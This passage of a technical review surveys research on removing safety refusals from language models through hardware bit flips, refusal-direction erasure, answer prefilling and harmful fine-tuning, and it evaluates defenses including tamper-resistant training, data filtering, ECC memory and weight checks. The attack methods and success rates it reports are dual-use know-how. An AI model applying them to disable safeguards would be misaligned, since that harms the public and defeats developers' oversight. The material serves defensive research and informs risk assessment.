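| Systems exposed to radiation | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 100,000 to 1 million |

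The trials on OPT-125M used a rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, which is at least 30 times the highest rate in this table and at least 30 million times the rates for error-corrected memory. They were a stress test, so their collapse rate of 5.2% does not predict how often models would collapse in a data center.

Wen and colleagues flipped random bits in models with 1 to 8 billion weights while the models solved mathematics problems or wrote code. At low error rates, the corrupted answers were usually readable but contained faulty reasoning. As the rate rose, answers to the mathematics problems began to mix languages or stop early, and finally became meaningless tokens. On coding tasks, the change was abrupt, and all the corrupted answers were meaningless at error rates above $10^{-9}$.

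For a model with seven billion weights at 16 bits each, that is only about 100 flips, which is hard to reconcile with OPT-125M usually surviving 200,000. The number format probably explains much of the difference. Wen and colleagues designed their tool for floating-point weights, while the OPT-125M experiment used 8-bit integers. In a 16-bit floating-point weight, a random flip has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the bit that can multiply the weight by 65,536, so about six of 100 random flips would hit it. A flip can't change an 8-bit integer by anything like that factor.

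The effect also depends on when the fault occurs. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) introduced one fault at a time into three models and tested them on 13 tasks. Faults did more damage while a model was reading the request or producing its first token than later in the answer. Mixture-of-experts models could partly correct random faults, although Galil and colleagues had ruined one such model with two chosen bit flips.

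Neither of these two studies reports results on refusal. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) likewise evaluates models by measures such as accuracy, perplexity and overlap with reference texts. Nobody seems to have published a test of refusal after bit flips scattered at random through a whole safety-trained model.

The closest experiments are those of Horvath and colleagues. Their computers encrypted the memory, so even a small fault turned at least 16 bytes into random data when the chip decrypted them. But the location of the damage was not random, because the researchers aimed the faults at parts of the model they expected to matter for refusal.

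Even then, the outcome depended on what the random data replaced. In simulations of temporary faults in compressed models, damage to a scale reduced refusals, but damage to the weights did not. A scale is a stored number that multiplies a whole block of weights, so corrupting it changes all of them.

The model's design also mattered. Random damage to 16-bit weights almost always produced some enormous values. In Llama 3.2, these spread to later layers and ruined the output. Gemma 3 rescales the output of each part of a layer, which reduced the damaged part's contribution to zero and left the rest of the model working. On real hardware, 70% of the faults that corrupted data in Gemma removed the targeted part's contribution entirely, while every such fault in Llama damaged the whole model. Removing certain parts of Gemma roughly halved its refusals.

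A random fault can thus remove much of a model's refusal behavior if it lands in the right place, but these experiments don't show how often that would happen if faults could land anywhere. The answer would probably differ between models and number formats, and it could be too small to measure by simple trials. If someone tested 1,000 random patterns of flips and refusal survived every time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, since

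$$(1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Researchers have met the same problem in ordinary use, where a model might behave dangerously on so few inputs that testers never come across one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines low-probability estimation as the task of estimating

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,\right]$$

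where $x$ is an input drawn at random from a distribution $D$, $M(x)$ is the model's output, and $C$ equals 1 if the output is of the kind to be avoided. If the probability is far below $1/n$, then $n$ samples will almost always contain no failures, and testers can't tell $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$.

One alternative is to look inside the model for conditions that would together produce the failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example in which a failure requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active on 1% of inputs and they are independent, the probability is $0.01^{20} = 10^{-40}$. This estimate can be calculated without an example of the failure, but like the calculation for five safeguards, it is unreliable if the independence assumption is wrong.

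Assuming independence can produce large errors, as the essay shows with a small network. One layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, the next layer computes the same function again, and the network then checks whether the two results agree, which they always do. A method that analyzes one layer at a time can't detect that both results come from the same function. If each result is "yes" half the time, the method treats them as independent and estimates that they agree half the time.

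Another example from the essay, restated with coins, shows how much one shared part can matter. Take 20 groups of three coins. A group passes if at least one of its coins lands heads, which has probability 7/8. If the groups share no coins, all 20 pass with probability $(7/8)^{20}$, or about 7%. If one coin belongs to every group, all 20 pass whenever it lands heads, so the probability is at least 50%.

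The Alignment Research Center still treats independence as a starting assumption that researchers should correct as they find shared structure. That structure is hard to find in a trained network because nobody has a list of which variables depend on each other.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes tests of such methods on small language models with one, two or four layers. Each test was to estimate the probability that a particular token, such as "tree," would be the model's top choice. The researchers picked tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They found the true rates by running each model about a billion times, but gave the methods only enough computing power for about 100,000 runs.

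The best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for that bias, without trying to explain how the model worked. The best method based on the model's internal activations did worse, though it still beat plain random sampling. It split each sample's activations into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and recombined parts from different samples to turn $n$ real samples into $n^2$ artificial ones.

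*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) explains why assuming independence can fail. Its method first transforms the activations so that their parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If $x$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then $x$ and $x^2$ have zero correlation, although $x$ determines $x^2$. Outlier activations, which also make some bit flips much more damaging than others, can leave this kind of dependence. In the paper's experiments, it mostly led to overestimates of rare-event probabilities, so assuming independence can make a failure look more likely than it is.

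Their own method still multiplies probabilities but doesn't assume independence. It gives each set of activations a score for how close it comes to producing the event, and sets a series of rising thresholds $L_1, \dots, L_K$:

$$\Pr(\text{event}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\left(\text{score} \ge L_k \mid \text{score} \ge L_{k-1}\right)$$

Each factor is the chance of passing a threshold given that the previous one was passed. An event with probability $10^{-8}$ might break down into eight steps of probability 1/10 each, and a few thousand samples are enough to estimate each of those quite well. The same rule would give the right answer for the five safeguards if someone measured how often the second fails when the first has failed, how often the third fails when the first two have, and so on.

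When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the earlier internal method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because its estimates tended to be too high. The new method relies on a fitted approximation of how activations are usually distributed, so a poor approximation can make its estimates wrong. Parulekar and Liu tested only small models, and these results may not carry over to models thousands of times larger.

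All of this research keeps the weights fixed and varies the inputs. To apply it to hardware faults, researchers would have to sample random weight changes and test each damaged model on many requests. For a deliberate attack, they would also need a distribution that describes how the attacker searches, since the search determines which changes the attacker is likely to find.

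## Can safety be built so that changing the weights does not remove it?

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control what other people do to them. Someone with unlimited data and computing power could even train a new model from scratch, so no design can protect against every possible change. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that defenses can at best make harmful tampering sufficiently burdensome.

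### A budget for the attacker

Tamper resistance is how well a model's safety survives deliberate changes to its weights. It only has a clear meaning relative to an attack budget, which specifies what the attacker can access, how much data and computing power they have, and how much of the model's ordinary ability must remain. For example, a model might still refuse harmful requests after 50 training steps on ten examples but stop refusing after 5,000 steps on a large dataset.

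Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, use such a budget to compare models. They assume that the attacker has the weights and can try many versions of each attack. They then take the most harmful result among the changed models that keep at least 90% of their original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning:

$$\max_{\theta' \in A(\theta)} h(\theta') \quad \text{subject to} \quad u(\theta') \ge 0.9\,u(\theta)$$

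Here $\theta$ is the original list of weights, $A(\theta)$ is the set of changed versions within the attacker's means, $h$ measures harmfulness and $u$ is the score on the ordinary test. Without the condition on $u$, an attack could look successful because it had ruined the model. When the researchers dropped that condition, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the ordinary test, down from 59%.

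This definition doesn't include the smallest number of changes that removes refusal. Suppose a new training method raised that number from 25 bits to 25 million. This would stop an attacker who has to flip bits through Rowhammer, but it might make no difference to one who has downloaded the weights. The second attacker needs data, computing time and skill, and none of these has to increase with the number of weights changed.

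An attack that needs few changes isn't necessarily quick, either. Coalson and colleagues spent about nine days finding 25 bits to flip, while Qi and colleagues needed only five training steps to undo much of the refusal in a model of the same size.

### Training against simulated attacks

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues introduced tampering attack resistance (TAR), which prepares a model for harmful fine-tuning by simulating it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, summarize the method. In each round, the developer runs several steps of a simulated attack, measures how harmful the attacked model has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same kind of attack will do less damage:

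$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\left[L_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\right] + \lambda\,L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)$$

In this formula, $a(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack $a$. The first term is the average harm over many such attacks, the second penalizes any loss of ordinary ability, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

A later method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. If $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{ordinary}}$ are the gradients for harmful and ordinary examples, a small training step of size $\eta$ on the harmful examples changes the loss on the ordinary ones by approximately

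$$\Delta L_{\text{ordinary}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{ordinary}} \cdot g_{\text{harm}}$$

SEAM trains a model so that the gradient for answering harmful requests and the gradient for ordinary tasks point in opposite directions. Anyone who then trains the model to answer harmful requests also raises its loss on ordinary tasks, which makes it worse at them.

These defenses have done much worse in other researchers' tests than in their developers' own. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested TAR soon after its release. Dombrowski and colleagues cite that study as evidence that small differences in training settings can defeat supposedly tamper-resistant safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that TAR damages fluency and unrelated abilities. According to Casper and colleagues, developers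 often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best defenses have lasted only several hundred training steps when other teams attacked them.

Hossain and colleagues retested a Llama 3 model that TAR's developers had released. Tampering raised its harmfulness score to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.88 for the unprotected model. But before tampering, the protected model scored about 18% on the ordinary test, while the unprotected one scored 45%. Eight points of the difference came from answers that didn't follow the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may come from the model being less capable.

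Kuo and colleagues attacked models protected by TAR and SEAM without training them. They erased a refusal direction, started the model's answer with a few agreeable words, or did both. These attacks raised the success rate from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. On one set of requests to a Llama 3.1 model, erasing a refusal direction raised the rate from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR.

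Both defenses have this weakness because they control the effect of training steps, and these attacks don't involve any. The models still had the harmful knowledge, so an attacker only had to get past the refusal.

The highest rates overstate how often a single edited model would answer, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 edited versions answered it. When they chose one version in advance, it answered 58% of the same requests with SEAM but only 6% with TAR. They also added direction erasing to the training itself, which reduced these attacks' success by 10 to 20%.

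### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models against nine kinds of tampering. The models had up to eight billion weights, and other researchers had already tried to protect five of them. The tampering included fine-tuning on harmless data, several forms of harmful fine-tuning, and a direct change to the model's internal activity. Their harmfulness score is higher when an answer is specific and convincing, so a vague answer scores low even if the model doesn't refuse.

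For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised the score above 0.74 while preserving the model's ordinary ability. A form of fine-tuning that borrows from jailbreaks was the most damaging, with the highest score in 14 of the 21 models. Its average score was 0.84, only slightly above those for plain harmful fine-tuning, which were 0.82 with full training and 0.81 with low-rank training.

Larger models were no safer. In a smaller experiment with low-rank training, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93, and the version with eight billion scored 0.83. For Qwen3, the scores were 0.86 with 32 billion weights and 0.81 with eight billion.

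Ordinary safety training did not consistently affect tamper resistance either. After tampering, finished Qwen3 models tended to be somewhat less harmful than their base versions, while finished Llama 3 models tended to be more harmful. The Llama difference seems to come from the quality of the answers, since the finished and base versions refused about equally often.

The researchers also applied seven defenses to each of three models. Four of them changed average harmfulness after malicious tampering by at most 0.04 in two of the models. Two others lowered the Llama models' scores on the ordinary test from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet average harmfulness after tampering was still at least 0.70.

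Some defenses worked against more limited attacks. In one experiment, the attacker could take at most 64 training steps, and only 2% of the training data was harmful. A defense called Booster, tuned for this attack, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in a Llama 3 base model. Against full-strength low-rank training, models protected by any version of the two defenses tested scored at least 0.82.

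Booster could therefore still help a company that runs a fine-tuning service, because the company can limit training and inspect the data. Booster offers little protection once the weights are public.

### Spreading refusal over more neurons

If refusal depends heavily on a few neurons, a developer can try to make more of the network contribute to it. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) identified the neurons that seemed most important for refusal and gradually disabled them during additional safety training, so the model had to learn to refuse with the remaining neurons. At the end, they switched the disabled neurons back on.

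They then attacked the new models by pruning neurons and by erasing a refusal direction. The table gives harmfulness scores from 0 to 1, and the pruning columns use the most harmful answer to each request over several rounds.

| Model (billions of weights) | Pruning: original / retrained | Retrained, three times as much pruning | Direction erased: original / retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2) | 0.71 / 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.80 / 0.08 |
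| Llama 3 (8) | 0.81 / 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.75 / 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 0.74 / 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.57 / 0.30 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 0.79 / 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.70 / 0.09 |

Extra safety training alone can't explain these improvements. In Gemma 2, the same training reduced the pruning score to 0.52 with no neurons disabled, 0.50 with random neurons disabled, and 0.23 with the neurons that mattered for refusal disabled. A different pruning method worked better against two of the retrained models, with scores of 0.44 in Qwen3 and 0.37 in Llama 3.2.

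The retrained models also remained useful. Their scores on a general-knowledge test changed by −3.2 to +0.7 points. They refused 1% to 4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, about as many as before, although they had been trained on other requests from the same collection. An earlier defense protected Llama 3 about as well against pruning and direction erasing, but it made the model refuse 48% of these harmless requests.

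Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's method distributes refusal over more neurons, which makes small edits less effective, but someone with the weights can make larger ones. The method does not obviously protect against harmful fine-tuning, which they exclude from their threat model, because a training step can change the new neurons along with the old ones.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The defenses that have lasted longest keep a model from learning the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on text that automatic filters had stripped of material related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and scores on unrelated tests didn't fall noticeably.

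The researchers then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, in up to 10,000 steps. The models still did much worse than an unfiltered model on biology questions used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The researchers estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defenses added after pre-training.

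Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that teaches a finished model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful material.

A refusal is easier to undo than a lack of knowledge because it is one decision that applies to many requests. A model that refuses already has the knowledge, so ten examples can teach it to answer questions on thousands of subjects that the examples don't cover. If the model lacks the knowledge, the attacker has to supply it.

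A simple calculation shows the difference. Telling a model to answer instead of refusing takes one bit of information. Giving it the answers to 1,000 unrelated questions with four equally likely options each takes

$$1{,}000 \times \log_2 4 = 2{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

Real facts are related, and a model can work some of them out from general science, so the gap may be smaller in practice. But training a model to answer questions doesn't by itself give it the facts it lacks.

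The attacker's main difficulty then shifts from computing to data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much training in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. Good training text may be much harder to obtain. Creating the harmless stand-in dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Nobody yet knows how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the damage it can do.

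Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts could answer easily with the right scientific abstract. The filtered models also did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this at first, but no combination of defenses worked once the model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract with the question.

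This may matter less when a person already has the right passage, because they may not need the model to read it. However, human experts search for technical information better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suggest the same may be true of models. If so, a model without the background knowledge would be a less useful research assistant, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

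A model needs no specialized knowledge to produce insults or agree to help with a crime. Two other research teams filtered toxic and other harmful text from pre-training and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that a model can learn from almost any text.

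Dangerous knowledge can also be hard to separate from useful knowledge. In computer security, attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, and it is still unclear how well filtering can work there. Casper and colleagues also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, so the details of the filter seem to matter.

The evidence for filtering comes mainly from small models without chat training, which O'Brien and colleagues tested with multiple-choice questions. One attack on the models' activations was surprisingly effective when the answer options were visible, but not when the model had to assess each answer separately. The researchers suspect the attack taught the models to guess better. They also tried to strengthen filtering by adding false information about biological threats to the training text, but this didn't clearly help and often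 raised the models' test scores.

### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Filtering has to happen before pre-training, so it can't help a developer whose model is already finished. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to collect the dangerous knowledge of a finished mixture-of-experts model in a few new experts, then remove those experts before release. They train the model further on both hazardous and general text. Both kinds of text change the router, but hazardous text changes only the new experts and general text changes only the original ones. The original experts gradually lose their hazardous knowledge because they are no longer trained on it.

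The developer can keep the full model for approved users and publish the version without the new experts. Some dangerous knowledge remains in the rest of the network, so the researchers also apply light unlearning, which alters the remaining weights to suppress that knowledge.

The table shows accuracy on a test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%. All the fine-tuning used the same harmless instructions. The unlearning column shows results for an existing method applied to the original model.

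| Model | Original | Unlearning: before / after fine-tuning | Experts removed | Full model fine-tuned, experts then removed | Experts removed, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 44.1% / 78.3% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4% / 82.0% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 29.2% / 60.8% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% |

Jin and colleagues emphasize the results in the fifth column, where the developer fine-tunes the full model. The new experts absorb much of what the model relearns about the hazardous subject, so removing them also removes that knowledge. In Qwen3.5, about 80% of the original reduction remains.

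A member of the public would start with the published model, which no longer has those experts. The last column is therefore a better guide to tamper resistance, and its results are much less favorable. Only about 40% of the reduction in Qwen3.5 survives fine-tuning, even though none of the data was chosen to restore the knowledge. The main experiments don't include deliberately harmful fine-tuning, which could restore more.

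In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning may have reversed the additional unlearning almost completely while leaving the effect of removing the experts intact. Removing the experts without the unlearning left scores of 62.9% in Qwen3.5 and 64.3% in Intern-S2, close to the 63.0% and 64.6% they scored after unlearning and then fine-tuning. Gemma 4 doesn't fit this pattern, because removal alone left a score of 70.2%, well above the 55.7% it reached after unlearning and fine-tuning.

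Computer-security knowledge returned more slowly. Qwen3.5's score fell from 57.6% to 28.2%, then rose to 35.9% when the researchers fine-tuned the model without its new experts.

The method somewhat reduced the models' ordinary abilities. The biology version of Qwen3.5 fell from 82.4% to 77.2% in general knowledge, and across the three biology models, most of the loss was in biology and health subjects. The security version of Gemma 4 fell from 71.4% to 53.6% in school mathematics, then recovered to 69.9% after the researchers fine-tuned the full model and removed the experts again.

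### What developers test before release

A developer that tests only the finished model may greatly underestimate what people can do with its weights. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

$$\text{compliance rate} \times \text{accuracy on hazardous knowledge}$$

A model that answers 5% of dangerous requests and has 85% accuracy scores about 0.04. If removing its safeguards raises compliance to 95%, its score rises to 0.81. A smaller model with 55% accuracy would score 0.52 at the same compliance rate.

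In the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, this difference between intact and altered models grew with model size. The larger models contained more knowledge, but refusals kept most of the intact models' scores low. The measure is only a rough guide because it combines how readily a model answers dangerous questions with how accurately it answers harmless ones.

Few developers report testing their models in this way. Casper and colleagues examined technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025, each from a different organization. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests. It tested gpt-oss before release by fine-tuning it for harmful purposes, and described the tests in a separate paper.

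Reports from the other nine, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft, did not mention such tests. Six of the ten reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. These companies may have done more than they published.

A developer that filters its training data still needs such tests. For example, removing cyberattack material might lower the model's score on a hacking test, but that score wouldn't measure how much of the skill someone could restore by fine-tuning the released weights.

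### The case for publishing weights

The simplest way to prevent tampering with weights is not to publish them, but withholding them would give up important benefits. People can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending private data to a company, and they can adapt it to languages or tasks that the developer neglected. Public weights also help keep a few companies from controlling the technology. According to Casper and colleagues, the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model. Most of what researchers know about refusal directions, safety neurons and bit flips also comes from models whose weights they could inspect.

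The economic benefits are harder to measure. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found few studies of open-weight models and relied partly on evidence about open-source software. They also cited GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, with growing participation from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable their safeguards. As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse, but they warn against treating this as proof of safety while models are improving. Licenses offer limited protection because developers often can't enforce them.

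Özcan and colleagues propose basing access to a model on the risks found in testing, instead of treating every model as either fully open or fully closed. A developer might first give a small group access, watch for unexpected uses and test altered copies, then publish the weights if the results are acceptable. This gives the developer time to change its mind before release. In April 2025, OpenAI was able to withdraw an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, because the company ran the model on its own computers. It has no comparable way to withdraw gpt-oss, whose weights it has published.

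## Can an operator protect the weights of a running model?

A company that runs a model on its own computers has the original weights, so it can compare them with the copy in memory and replace whatever has changed. Nobody can do that for a copy that someone else has downloaded and edited. The bit flips that Coalson and colleagues made in a graphics card's memory lasted only until the model was fully reloaded. An operator can therefore accept that refusal is easy to remove, as long as it prevents the flips, limits their effect or notices them quickly.

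Restoring the weights takes time. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) point out in *BitFlipScope* that storage and network speed limit how fast an operator can compare or reload billions of weights. Saved copies often consist of many partial files, which can also be corrupted. Reloading doesn't remove the cause either, so an attacker who still has access to the card can change the weights again.

### Error-correcting memory

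Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits with each block of data. A simple version would store every bit four times, so that the only valid patterns are 0000 and 1111. If one bit flips and the memory reads 0001, the original was probably 0000, and the memory can repair it. After two flips it reads 0011, which is equally close to both valid patterns, so the memory can detect the error but not repair it. After three flips it reads 0111, and the memory wrongly changes it to 1111. Real ECC needs far fewer extra bits, but the kind in NVIDIA's workstation cards has the same limits. It corrects one flip in a block and detects two, but three can corrupt the data without being detected.

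Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits in a graphics card's memory with Rowhammer. They found eight flips in four memory banks of an NVIDIA A6000, and a single flip cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. ECC can correct all the flips they found, because each was alone in its block. In a July 2025 security notice, NVIDIA cited the researchers' finding that ECC mitigates the problem (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). On the A6000, ECC slows machine learning by up to 10% and uses 6.25% of the memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) gives this overhead as a reason some users leave ECC off.

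In spring 2026, researchers presented three attacks that used bit flips on a graphics card to take over the whole computer. Two worked only if the computer's IOMMU, which restricts the parts of main memory a device can reach, was off. The third, *GPUBreach*, worked with it on, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). The count of 5 to 25 flips matters much less in such an attack, because someone who can write anywhere in the card's memory can change as many weights as they like, as if they had downloaded the model.

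ECC stopped all three attacks, but it did not stop the next one. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, tested four NVIDIA workstation cards with a type of memory called GDDR6. With ECC off, they caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the 2025 study. When flips are that common, some of them land in the same block. If $n$ flips fall independently into $m$ blocks, the expected number of pairs that share a block is

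$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

The 2025 study found about two flips per memory bank. If flips land independently, two flips in a bank with 8.4 million blocks have a 1 in 8.4 million chance of sharing a block. The most vulnerable card in the new study, an A5000, had about 23,600 flips and 4.2 million blocks per bank, so we would expect 66 pairs of flips to share a block in each bank, or about 265 in the four banks tested. The researchers found 306 double errors, so assuming independence works fairly well here. ECC looked sufficient in 2025 because the number of double errors grows with the square of the number of flips, and that study found very few flips.

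The researchers could test only the A6000 with ECC on, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three cards didn't let them enable it. They caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each made the card unusable until a reset. They also gained full control of the host computer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* credits them with doing this on all four cards with ECC on, which the paper doesn't claim.

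NVIDIA issued new guidance in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among scientists, operators should keep ECC on but not treat it as complete protection. They should also turn on IOMMU isolation, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares a card. A driver update can't fully fix the problem because it lies in the hardware. IOMMU isolation can also fail, as Lin and colleagues bypassed it in one case that involved a silent error. They add that error logs can miss silent errors, and that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable when there are very many.

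The attack caused no flips on the tested cards with HBM or GDDR6X memory, or on newer cards with GDDR6. The 2025 study had also found none on an A100, a data-center card with HBM. This is reassuring for operators that use such cards, but it doesn't prove that the memory is immune. Someone may find a more effective attack, as the same laboratory did for GDDR6 within about a year. Newer types of memory, HBM3 and GDDR7, also correct some errors inside the chip, so single flips could go undetected in tests.

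The attacks described here all took place in research settings, and there seems to be no publicly known case of anyone using Rowhammer to remove the safety behavior of a model in real use. Such an attack could go unreported more easily than most break-ins, because reloading the model erases the altered weights. But an attacker needs access to the right card, a suitable configuration and a lot of preparation, and misusing an open-weight model is much easier.

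### Checking the stored weights

If the hardware fails to prevent a bit flip, software may still detect it. The operator computes a short signature for each group of weights while they are known to be correct, then recomputes it while the model runs to check for changes. *Rotated Robustness* tested one such method, RADAR, which stores two bits for every 512 weights and added only 0.05% to the model's storage.

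Checking the weights with RADAR made reading a request take 2% to 5% longer, but producing each new token took 123% longer in a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights and 131% longer in a larger Mistral model. When a model reads a long request, it uses each weight for many tokens at once, so the check adds little to the total work. When it writes, it produces one token at a time and has to repeat the check for each. RADAR was designed for other hardware and smaller networks, so a version built for language models might be faster. An operator that can tolerate a few minutes of corrupted answers could also check every few minutes instead of at every token.

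A two-bit signature has only four possible values, so different sets of weights often share one, and RADAR misses any change that leaves the signature the same. A long cryptographic hash would practically eliminate these misses, but it takes more computation and still requires reading every weight.

What happens after detection matters just as much. RADAR suppresses a damaged group instead of restoring it, which works badly when the damage is widespread. In the stress test that flipped three in every 10,000 bits at random, the chance that a group of 512 eight-bit weights contained at least one flip was

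$$1 - (1 - 0.0003)^{4096} \approx 0.71$$

With RADAR protection, all four models tested collapsed in every one of 1,000 trials, compared with at most 3.4% of trials without protection. RADAR did better against a few carefully chosen bit flips and delayed the collapse of several models, but all eight models in that test still collapsed within 100 flips.

An operator with a clean copy can restore the original weights, which is better for safety behavior than suppressing the damaged part. Horvath and colleagues found that removing certain parts of a Gemma model roughly halved its refusals, so suppression could remove the behavior the operator is trying to protect.

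Another approach is to test what the model computes. LM-Fix, an earlier method that Karamat and colleagues describe, regularly runs one fixed input through the model and compares the result with a stored reference. It can then repair damaged weights from backup data without a full reload, and it uses up to 5% more memory. But a single input doesn't test every part of the network, so bit flips that barely affect its result go unnoticed. If the input were an ordinary question, a change that mattered mainly for harmful requests might barely alter the result.

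### Limiting the values

A bit flip that multiplies a weight by 65,536 usually pushes it far outside the normal range for its layer. An operator can record the smallest and largest weight in each layer and, before every answer, reset any weight outside that range to the nearest limit. This doesn't restore the original value, but it removes most of the error.

Coalson and colleagues tested this defense and three others against their bit-flip attack. They also tested three of the four against an attacker who planned for the defense. Each row of the table averages results for three models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The last two rows cover a slightly different set of models from the first two.

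| Defense | Attack success without it | With it | Attacker who planned for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting activations | 87.2% | 87.2% | Not tested |
| Limiting weights | 87.2% | 9.6% | 70.2% |
| Steering answers with a safer version of the model | 88.9% | 41.5% | 86.0% |
| Having the model consider the user's intent first | 88.9% | 7.8% | 88.7% |

Limiting activations had no effect, although a similar cap had protected one of the image classifiers that Hong and colleagues tested in 2019. Language models normally produce some very large activations, so the limits have to be wide. The researchers think the bit flips never pushed activations beyond those limits.

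Limiting the weights reduced attack success to about 9.4%, the rate for unmodified models. An attacker who knew about the limit reached 70.2%. The limit still helped against this attacker, but how much depended on the model. It lowered success from 86.8% to 64.2% in Llama 2, but only from 80.5% to 78.6% in the smallest Qwen2 model.

The defense that had the model consider the user's intent gave the best result against an unprepared attacker and the worst against a prepared one. It changes the prompt, and bit flips chosen for one form of prompt may fail with another. This protects an operator only while the attacker doesn't know which prompt the operator uses.

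A limit on weights can also detect changes to the model. Every weight in an intact model lies within the range recorded for its layer, so a single weight outside that range proves that the model has changed, and the operator can reload it instead of continuing with a patched one. This check would miss changes like those in *SBFA*, where one bit flip ruined a model although the altered weight stayed within its layer's normal range.

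### Finding the damaged part

An operator that knows its model has changed may want to repair only the damaged part. Karamat and colleagues propose two ways to find that part. If a clean copy is available, they run the same input through both models and compare the activations layer by layer. The activations match until they reach the damage, so the damage is probably in the first layer where they differ. The operator then needs to compare and restore only that layer's weights, which are about 3% of the total in a model with 32 similar layers.

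The other method works without a clean copy. Each layer adds its output $F(x)$ to the residual stream, and the researchers scale that contribution up or down by a factor $\alpha$:

$$x' = x + \alpha F(x)$$

They try eight values of $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 1.4 and add up how much each one changes the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \sum_{\alpha} \left|\,\text{Loss}(\alpha) - \text{Loss}(1)\,\right|$$

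In an undamaged layer, small adjustments should have small effects. A layer where they have unusually large effects probably contains the fault, and the operator can reduce that layer's contribution. This method can't identify the damaged weight or recover its value, so it is more useful for a device with no backup of the weights than for a company that has one.

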